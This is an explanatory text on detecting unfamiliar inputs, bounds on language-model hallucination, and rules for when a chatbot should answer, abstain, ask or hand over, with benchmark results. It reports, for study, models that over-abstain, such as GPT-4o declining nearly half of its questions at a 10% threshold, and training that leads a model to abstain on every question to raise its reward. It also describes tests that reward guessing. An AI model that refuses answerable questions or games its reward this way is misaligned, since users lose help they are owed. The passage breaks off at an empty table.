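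*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also objects to the other two approaches. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar but blurred cat and certain about an unfamiliar toaster, so its uncertainty does not measure unfamiliarity. Distance does not measure it either, because a network that has learned to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart may ignore whatever would distinguish a toaster from all of them. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs do not fix this mismatch.

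### Current detection results

Detectors' performance still varies widely across kinds of unfamiliar images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The comparison uses AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

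| Detector | AUROC on nature photographs | AUROC on textures | Average AUROC on three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.906 | 0.887 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of these four detectors on textures and by far the worst on nature photographs. Someone who tested the detectors only on textures would have chosen the wrong one for a wildlife camera.

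Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the known categories. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that uses a vision-language model to judge familiarity from both text and images. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, its AUROC was 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, whose images are closer to the ImageNet categories. This means that when a NINCO image was paired with an ImageNet image, the detector rated the NINCO image as more familiar about 16% of the time. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the detector separated out handwritten digits perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.918.

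These results may overstate how well the detector works. The objects count as unfamiliar because their names are missing from the list of known categories, but vision-language models learn from huge collections of captioned images, which may have included many of them. The detector could perform worse on objects that are new to the model.

The training method may also affect how well a detector spots unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines this by testing 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. It also measures detection separately for familiar images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. This is useful because a detector may mostly pick out difficult images, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

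### When detection is impossible to learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method that sees only familiar examples could guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs. Detection counts as learnable if, given enough examples, the method gets as close as we like to the best detector available to it, for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

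This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, suppose 10% of a car camera's normal frames are dark because they were taken at night, and mud on the lens produces identical frames. The best rule for dark frames depends on how common the mud is.

| Muddy frames per 1,000 | Errors if the detector accepts dark frames | Errors if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99 |
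| 500 | 500 | 50 |

The training frames all come from a clean lens, so they are the same in both cases. No method can learn from them which rule is better, no matter how many frames it gets.

Fang and colleagues state the underlying condition as an equation. For a single pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, detection is learnable only if

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

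for every possible share α of unfamiliar inputs. In the camera example, always accepting gives no detection errors on familiar frames, and always rejecting gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule gets both kinds of dark frame right, so the left-hand side is above zero.

In a longer version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for AUROC. They also show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. One theorem applies under three conditions:

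- For every input, at least one of the available rules would reject it.
- The rules have limited complexity, in the sense that their VC dimension is finite. This is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.
- The rules can accept infinitely many inputs.

Roughly, unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the training examples, and a rule of limited complexity can't exclude every gap.

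For fully connected networks, when there is no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, because there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images of just 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels.

The theorems don't rule out detectors that work in narrower settings. Fang and colleagues show that when there are finitely many familiar sources, detection is learnable if a single rule can be nearly optimal for both the familiar inputs and every permitted kind of unfamiliar input. They expect this condition to hold when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style, which fits the good results on textures and digits. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

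Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because it demands uniform learnability, which means that a given number of examples must be enough for every case. If harder cases may need more examples, several problems that are impossible under the uniform requirement become learnable. But engineers who don't know how hard their case is would still not know when they had collected enough examples.

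### Paying people to find confident errors

A tester can also search for the errors directly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) made this search a paid game in *Beat the Machine*. Their classifiers judged whether web pages contained material that advertisers would want to avoid, such as hate speech. Online workers looked for pages that a classifier would get wrong and earned more if it was confident in its mistake. The workers found more errors than a conventional check of sampled pages did, and the errors were more serious.

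Without the bonus for confidence, workers could earn money by submitting borderline pages, which ordinary filtering would find anyway. A tester who copies the method should also pay less for near duplicates, or a worker who discovers one weakness may submit the same trick hundreds of times. Workers still find only the errors they think to look for.

### Guided and automated searches

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, made the search more systematic. They give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats, which will probably label a white dog as a cat, with high confidence. Errors like this tend to occur together, so finding one helps locate others.

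1. A program takes the cases that the classifier labelled with high confidence and groups them by their features and confidence.
2. A person checks the correct label for a few cases in each group.
3. The program then picks more cases from the groups where the person found errors, while still trying the others occasionally.

Suppose 100 of the library chatbot's 160 confident errors are among 400 answers about closing times. A person who checks 100 confident answers at random will find about two errors. If the search leads the person to the answers about closing times, 100 checks there will find about 25. But this works only if the program groups the answers in a way that brings the errors together. If it grouped them by length, the errors might be spread evenly, and the search would do no better than random checking.

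Developers can automate more of this search with language models. One model writes questions similar to those the chatbot has already got wrong, the chatbot answers them, and another model checks the answers against a reference document. The process then repeats with the new errors. The grading model needs the reference document because it might share the chatbot's mistakes if it relied on what it learned in training.

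A program with access to a classifier's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most raise the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues changed noise images this way, in 200 small steps each. Their ordinary networks ended with an average confidence of 1.00 on images that showed nothing recognizable. This kind of search can prove that confident errors exist, but the inputs it finds may never occur in use.

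### Auditing confident answers at random

None of these searches measures how common confident errors are, because they target cases where errors are likely. Finding 25 errors in 100 checked answers about closing times does not mean that the chatbot gets 25% of all its confident answers wrong.

Measuring the overall rate of confident errors requires a random sample. The tester might draw 300 of the 8,000 confident answers and check each against an independent source. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the chatbot has probably made between 60 and 340 confident errors. This audit is inefficient at finding individual errors, so it makes sense to do the search as well. The tester can use the search to find errors to fix, and the audit to check whether fixing them has lowered the overall rate.

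### Estimating the chance of something new

An audit covers only the kinds of case that have already occurred. The Good-Turing estimate, which comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the cases seen so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

The chance that the next case is of a new type is about n₁/N, where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If engineers sort 10,000 driving scenes into types, such as "cyclist at a roundabout", and 60 types appear exactly once, that chance is about 60/10,000, or 0.6%.

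If one of the 10,000 scenes is removed at random, the chance that its type is absent from the other 9,999 is 60/10,000, because 60 of the scenes are the only ones of their type. The next scene has nearly the same chance of being a new type, provided the scenes are independent and come from the same source.

If another 40 types appeared exactly twice, the estimate's 95% margin of error is about 0.23 percentage points, using a standard approximation. The estimate also doesn't show what the new scenes will be, how many types remain or whether the system will handle them badly.

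The estimate depends heavily on how the engineers define a type. If they split "cyclist at a roundabout" by weather, time of day and colour of bicycle, many more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they treat every scene as unique, the chance of a new type becomes 100%.

Counting video frames as separate scenes causes the opposite problem. A fallen tree that a car passed once may appear in 30 frames, so its type would be counted 30 times. Few types would then be counted exactly once, and the estimate could fall almost to zero even if the car meets something new on every trip.

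### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a system has no failures in a series of trials, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. For a system that makes a million trips, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures.

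The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate is the same in the test as in use, and that the testers notice every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 100 repeats of 30 routes, and the system always does the same thing on the same route, there are only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is about 10%.

The bound may not hold if conditions change. Suppose all the trials took place in summer, and 20% of winter trips are in snow. At best, the bound still holds for the other 80%, but the testers have no evidence about snow. In the worst case, the system fails on every snowy trip, and the winter failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 20%. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, because a car that moves to another country will meet new types of scene far more often than estimated from its old records. Engineers also need to repeat the failure test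 after they update the system, because the earlier trials tested the old version.

### Counting the facts a language model has not seen

The same count gives a lower bound on how often a language model will hallucinate before post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". Georgia Tech announced that *Nature* would publish an article by the same researchers, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

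The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proof starts by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of recognising them. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones.

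1. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from E.
2. Use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a statement as true if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements.
3. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these falsehoods more than 10% of the time in total.
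4. Suppose it also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text. If the model matches the training text well, about 30% of its own output also consists of statements below the threshold. True statements can fill only a little of this, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be false.
5. The model therefore generates falsehoods at least 40% of the time, apart from small corrections. As a classifier it was wrong on 10% of one half of the test and 30% of the other, or 20% overall. The rate of false output is at least twice that.

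In symbols, this is

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_IIV is the model's error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject. δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

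If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model classifying birthday statements as true or false cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It can reject all 365 dates, or accept the right one along with many wrong ones. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the test are about such people. A model that rejects all of these is wrong on 20% of the true half, which is 10% of the whole test, so it must generate false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

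Nobody can count the birthdays that are missing from the training data, but the Good-Turing method estimates their share from the birthdays that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are absent. The bound holds even if the model has memorised every fact that appears once, because those facts are only used to estimate how many are missing.

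The full bound includes the margin for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, less δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%, and with 10,000 the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

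The assumptions simplify real training. All the training statements are true, each fact has one wording, and the questions come from the same source as the training text. The error rate would probably be higher if some training statements were false, or if users asked about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

The bound also applies only to facts with no pattern. Language models make other errors because they represent a task badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

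The bound also doesn't show that the false answers come with high confidence. If a person's birthday is missing from a base model's training data, the model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, so the date it gives would have a very low probability. A user who reads a single answer would see only the date, but token probabilities or repeated sampling would show how uncertain the model was.

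### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model will hallucinate on some questions. In part of their argument, roughly, they number all possible language models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

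Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could combine a database of answers with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, but accepts that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer.

The two sides mean different things by hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any answer that differs from the correct one, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct answer, while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues' reply seems right under the usual meaning of the word, and the list argument shows that no model can answer everything correctly.

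The reply is less reassuring about chatbots people would want to use. By the bound above, a model that makes few errors on arbitrary facts must have a large δ, so it can't match its training text as closely as pre-training encourages. Post-training can make the match less close, but tests that reward guessing discourage this. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

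The database avoids errors because it has an exact list of the questions it can answer. A chatbot has no such list, so it must estimate from its weights and context whether it can answer correctly. If the library's chatbot gives the wrong closing day with high confidence, the option to say "I don't know" won't help, because nothing triggers that response.

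## Deciding when to answer, ask or abstain

A chatbot that can say "I don't know" still needs a rule for when to say it. The right rule depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being correct is p, the average score for answering is

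p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 when L is 3 and to 0.9 when L is 9. For example, if a correct closing time saves a library visitor 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, L is 9, so the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

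System A, the overconfident system from the calibration test, was right on 510 of 600 answers at 0.95 confidence, 180 of 300 at 0.70, and 50 of 100 at 0.50. The table shows its total score if it answers only some of these groups.

| Groups answered | Accuracy of the answers | Score at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.74 | 740 | 480 | −40 | −1,600 |
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.77 | 690 | 480 | 60 | −1,200 |
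| 0.95 only | 0.85 | 510 | 420 | 240 | −300 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so System A answers only the 0.95 group and scores 240, the best result available. Its overconfidence does no harm, because the group's true accuracy of 0.85 is also above the threshold. At L = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so System A answers the same group and scores −300. It should have abstained and scored 0, because the group's true accuracy is below the threshold. Miscalibration lowers the score when the threshold falls between the stated confidence and the true accuracy.

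Good calibration isn't enough either. System B gave every answer a confidence of 0.74, so it can only answer everything or nothing. At L = 3 it correctly abstains every time and scores 0, while System A, with the same overall accuracy but better discrimination, scores 240.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. This is the same as setting L to 0, which makes the threshold 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

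Kalai and colleagues compared language models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. A student who remembers only that an event happened in autumn does best to guess a date, such as "September 30". In their 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of marking, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

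On SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. But if each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues also checked ten widely used tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing made-up facts may get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scores may favour models that guess. This argument is plausible, but without a comparison of models trained with and without an error penalty, the article doesn't show how much of the problem comes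 from scoring.

Adding a calibration score to a test would not fully solve this, because a model that answers every question wrongly has a calibration error of 0 if it states 0% confidence each time.

Some prominent tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes one, AA-Omniscience, among the nine tests in the company's main ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

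### Open rubrics

An error penalty is of limited use if the model isn't given it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rule in the question. The model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

Their version gives credit for abstaining instead of taking points away for errors. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining scores t, where t = L/(1 + L). For L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing the result by 0.25 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, so the two versions reward the same decisions.

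In February 2026, the researchers used open rubrics to test four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the program returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

The table gives the average score per question. The last two columns show the scores that Moon (2026) quotes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* for the models without the check.

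| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the check | L = 1, rule stated | With the check | L = 3, rule stated | L = 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also removed some correct answers, so accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at L = 1 and also helped at L = 3 and L = 9.

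Without the check, all four models scored below 0 at the two higher penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy and the lowest score at L = 9.

When errors carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. They report the small gain in that case as a benefit of the check, but it came from the replacement prompt. The check takes about three model calls instead of one, and it can't catch an error that the model makes in both answers.

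Open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, remove the advantage that o4-mini gets from guessing. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%. But chatbot users rarely say how serious an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

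A model can abstain more often without following the threshold it was given. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using up to 1,000 short factual questions with open rubrics at several thresholds.

All 12 versions scored below 0 at a threshold of 0.75. Moon then added a line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", which raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But the models still responded wrongly to changes in the threshold. When Moon kept this line and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points.

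Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the wording has changed its estimate of its chance of being right. On average, the models broke this rule at least once on 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%.

One possible explanation is that the models can't estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this in a smaller experiment by showing a model its own answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates on real questions rose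 by only about 3 percentage points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

Applying the threshold in ordinary software is more reliable. Moon had each model answer every question, took its P(True), the probability it gives to its own answer being true, and corrected that number using graded answers. A program then showed the answer only if the corrected number was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models that had the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. With L = 1, these results are worth about 0.18 and 0.05 points per question, respectively. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, both methods scored close to 0.

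These models were small, and the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' work did respond to the threshold. A tester should still try several thresholds on the product, because a high abstention rate at a single threshold shows very little.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

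The main result is a net score from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This sets L to 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who needs a threshold of 90% can't rely on the ranking. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original study. The best model at that time, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

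Scores have risen a great deal since then. On 1 November 2026, the top net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is larger than the rise in scores.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

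hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its rate is 8/10, or 80%. Another gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45, so its rate is 45/90, or 50%. The second model has the lower rate but gives more than five times as many wrong answers.

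Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

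| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Score per 100 at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

The figures in the table are approximate because they come from rounded results. They also hold only if each model would behave the same under a different penalty, which it might not if the prompt stated one. On these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer.

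Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 46. Together, these figures mean it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It avoided errors partly by declining, or only partly answering, at least half of the test.

### Conformal abstention

The answer threshold works only if confidence is well calibrated near it. Conformal methods don't need this calibration because they set the threshold directly from graded cases. The library could use one to aim for its chatbot giving wrong answers to at most 5% of enquiries.

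1. Engineers collect 99 enquiries like those the chatbot will receive, each with a known answer.
2. They run the chatbot and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
3. They list the wrong answers in order, from the most confident to the least.
4. They set the cut-off at the confidence of the fifth wrong answer on the list. The chatbot will answer only when its confidence is higher than this.

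For example, if the five most confident wrong answers have confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86, the cut-off is 0.86. Four of the 99 test enquiries would still get a wrong answer.

This works because the chatbot gives only answers with a confidence above 0.86. If it gives a wrong answer to a new enquiry, that answer must be among the five most confident wrong answers when the new enquiry is added to the 99. If the new enquiry comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be in the top five, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5 in 100. The proof doesn't require the confidences to be calibrated.

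This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all enquiries, not as a share of the answers given. If the chatbot answers only 20 of every 100 enquiries and 5 of those answers are wrong, it meets the target even though a quarter of its answers are wrong.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 enquiries that the engineers might have drawn. With about one such set in 20, the chatbot's true error rate would be above 9%. The rate would vary less between larger sets. It can also be much higher for one group, such as people who write in Yoruba, than for users overall.

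A conformal cut-off doesn't help when a system's confidence fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. System B's wrong answers all have a confidence of 0.74, so if the engineers applied the method to it, the cut-off would be 0.74 and the system would never answer.

Classifiers can use a similar method to produce a short list of labels. The engineers take 99 photographs and record the probability the classifier gave to each one's correct label. Suppose the tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.2. For a new photograph, the classifier lists every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If its probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the list is "cat or dog". By the same reasoning, the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. The system could answer when the list has one label and pass the photograph to a person when it has more.

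All of this depends on future cases resembling the graded ones. If the library moves its early closing from Wednesday to Thursday after the engineers collect their test set, the chatbot will still answer "Wednesday" with the same high confidence. The cut-off won't block that answer, because it counted as correct when the engineers set the cut-off. The second guarantee fails for a photograph of a toaster, because the correct label isn't among those available to list.

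Moon measured how such a mismatch affects thresholds applied in software, which rely on the same resemblance as conformal methods. Moon corrected P(True) on trivia questions, then used it on another set of questions, PopQA. Half of the PopQA questions in the study were about less popular subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had always abstained. When Moon instead corrected P(True) on PopQA and used it on trivia, the system was too cautious but still scored higher than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

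Engineers should therefore collect the graded cases from real use and repeat the procedure whenever the questions, the facts or the model change.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decide for itself whether to answer. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 2,276 trivia questions. Each prompt contained a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, an instruction never to abstain, or no rule. The model learned to give its own answer if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold, and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

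The trained model did not apply the rule consistently to thresholds it hadn't seen. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered about 1% and did not score clearly better than a model that always abstains. It declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 0.75 of answering correctly.

The learned caution was also fragile. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" and left the threshold in the prompt at 0.75, the share of questions the model answered rose from 1% to more than 90%.

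Training on four thresholds instead of two helped the model become more cautious as the threshold rose. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The request for a short reply still removed this effect.

The same training with two thresholds worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, its average score per question rose from −0.05 to 0.09. The poor results for OLMo may therefore not apply to other models, though this was a single training run tested on 500 questions.

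Moon also reports that Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, and that at high penalties these models did better than a threshold applied from outside. This suggests that training is more promising for a product with one known use, such as answering questions about medicines, than for a chatbot whose errors vary widely in seriousness.

*I-CALM*, a 2026 study that put scoring rules in the prompt, found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the error penalty. It also found that Llama 3 8B answered far fewer questions when explicitly instructed to say "I don't know". Both results fit Moon's finding that mentioning abstention has a larger effect than the threshold.

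Another risk of reinforcement learning with error penalties is that the model may learn to abstain every time, as Che and colleagues found. A simple calculation suggests how. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model gets half its answers right, answering earns an average of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, while abstaining earns 0. Unless the model can already tell its good answers from its bad ones, the quickest way to raise its average reward is to stop answering. Once it always abstains, every response earns 0, so the rewards no longer provide information about which questions it could have answered.

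### The cost of abstaining too often

Every threshold rejects some correct answers. When System A answers only its 0.95 group, it declines 400 questions, of which it would have got 230 right and 170 wrong. At L = 3, declining them avoids 510 points in penalties and gives up 230 points for correct answers, a net gain of 280. At L = 1, it avoids only 170 points in penalties and still gives up 230, a net loss of 60, so the threshold is too strict.

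A model may also abstain far more often than its instructions call for. Moon, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated confidence threshold for answering was only 10%. Unless nearly half of the questions were almost impossible for it, GPT-4o withheld many answers it should have given.

The rule so far treats abstaining as free, but a person who gets no answer may have to queue at a desk or do without help. If abstaining costs c points, answering is better when

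p − (1 − p) × L > −c, so p > (L − c) / (1 + L)

With L = 3 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. System A should then also answer its 0.70 group, because 60% of those answers are right. Answering only the 0.95 group would score 240 − 400 = −160, and adding the 0.70 group raises the score to −40.

If c is larger than L, the threshold is below 0, so the system should always give its best answer. This can happen in an emergency, when any reasonable guess is better than a delay. The system can still state how unsure it is.

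Testers can measure excessive caution by running the system twice, once with its normal rule and once with an instruction always to answer. The measure is the share of questions declined in the first run that the system answers correctly in the second. For System A's 0.95 rule, this is 230 out of 400, or 58%. Testers should report this share with the error rate, because a system that declines every question makes no errors.

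### When to ask a question

A clarifying question is often more useful than "I don't know." If someone asks "When does the library close?" and the town has two libraries, the chatbot can ask which one they mean.

Asking is worthwhile if it raises the expected score by more than the points deducted for inconveniencing the user. Suppose the chatbot has a 60% chance of guessing the right library and closing time, and L is 3. Answering now earns an expected 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, and abstaining earns 0. If the visitor's reply would raise the chance of a correct answer to 95%, answering after the reply earns an expected 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. Even with 0.1 points deducted for the inconvenience of the extra question, asking earns 0.7 and is the best choice.

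But asking a question doesn't help if the reply can't change the decision. If the reply would only raise the chatbot's chance of being right to 70%, still below the 75% threshold, the chatbot would have to abstain anyway and would lose 0.1 points by asking.

The chatbot should also ask for something specific. "Please upload the photograph again, because it did not arrive" lets a patient know how to fix the problem. "I can't help with that" may lead them to give up or to describe the rash in words, which makes a mirage answer more likely.

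### When to hand over a case

Handing over means passing the case to a person or a more reliable system. Suppose a librarian answers 98% of enquiries correctly, and we deduct 0.6 points per enquiry for the librarian's time. At L = 3, each enquiry handed to the librarian scores an average of 0.98 − 0.06 − 0.6 = 0.32 points.

| Enquiries | Score if System A answers | Score if the librarian answers | Better choice |
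|---|---|---|---|
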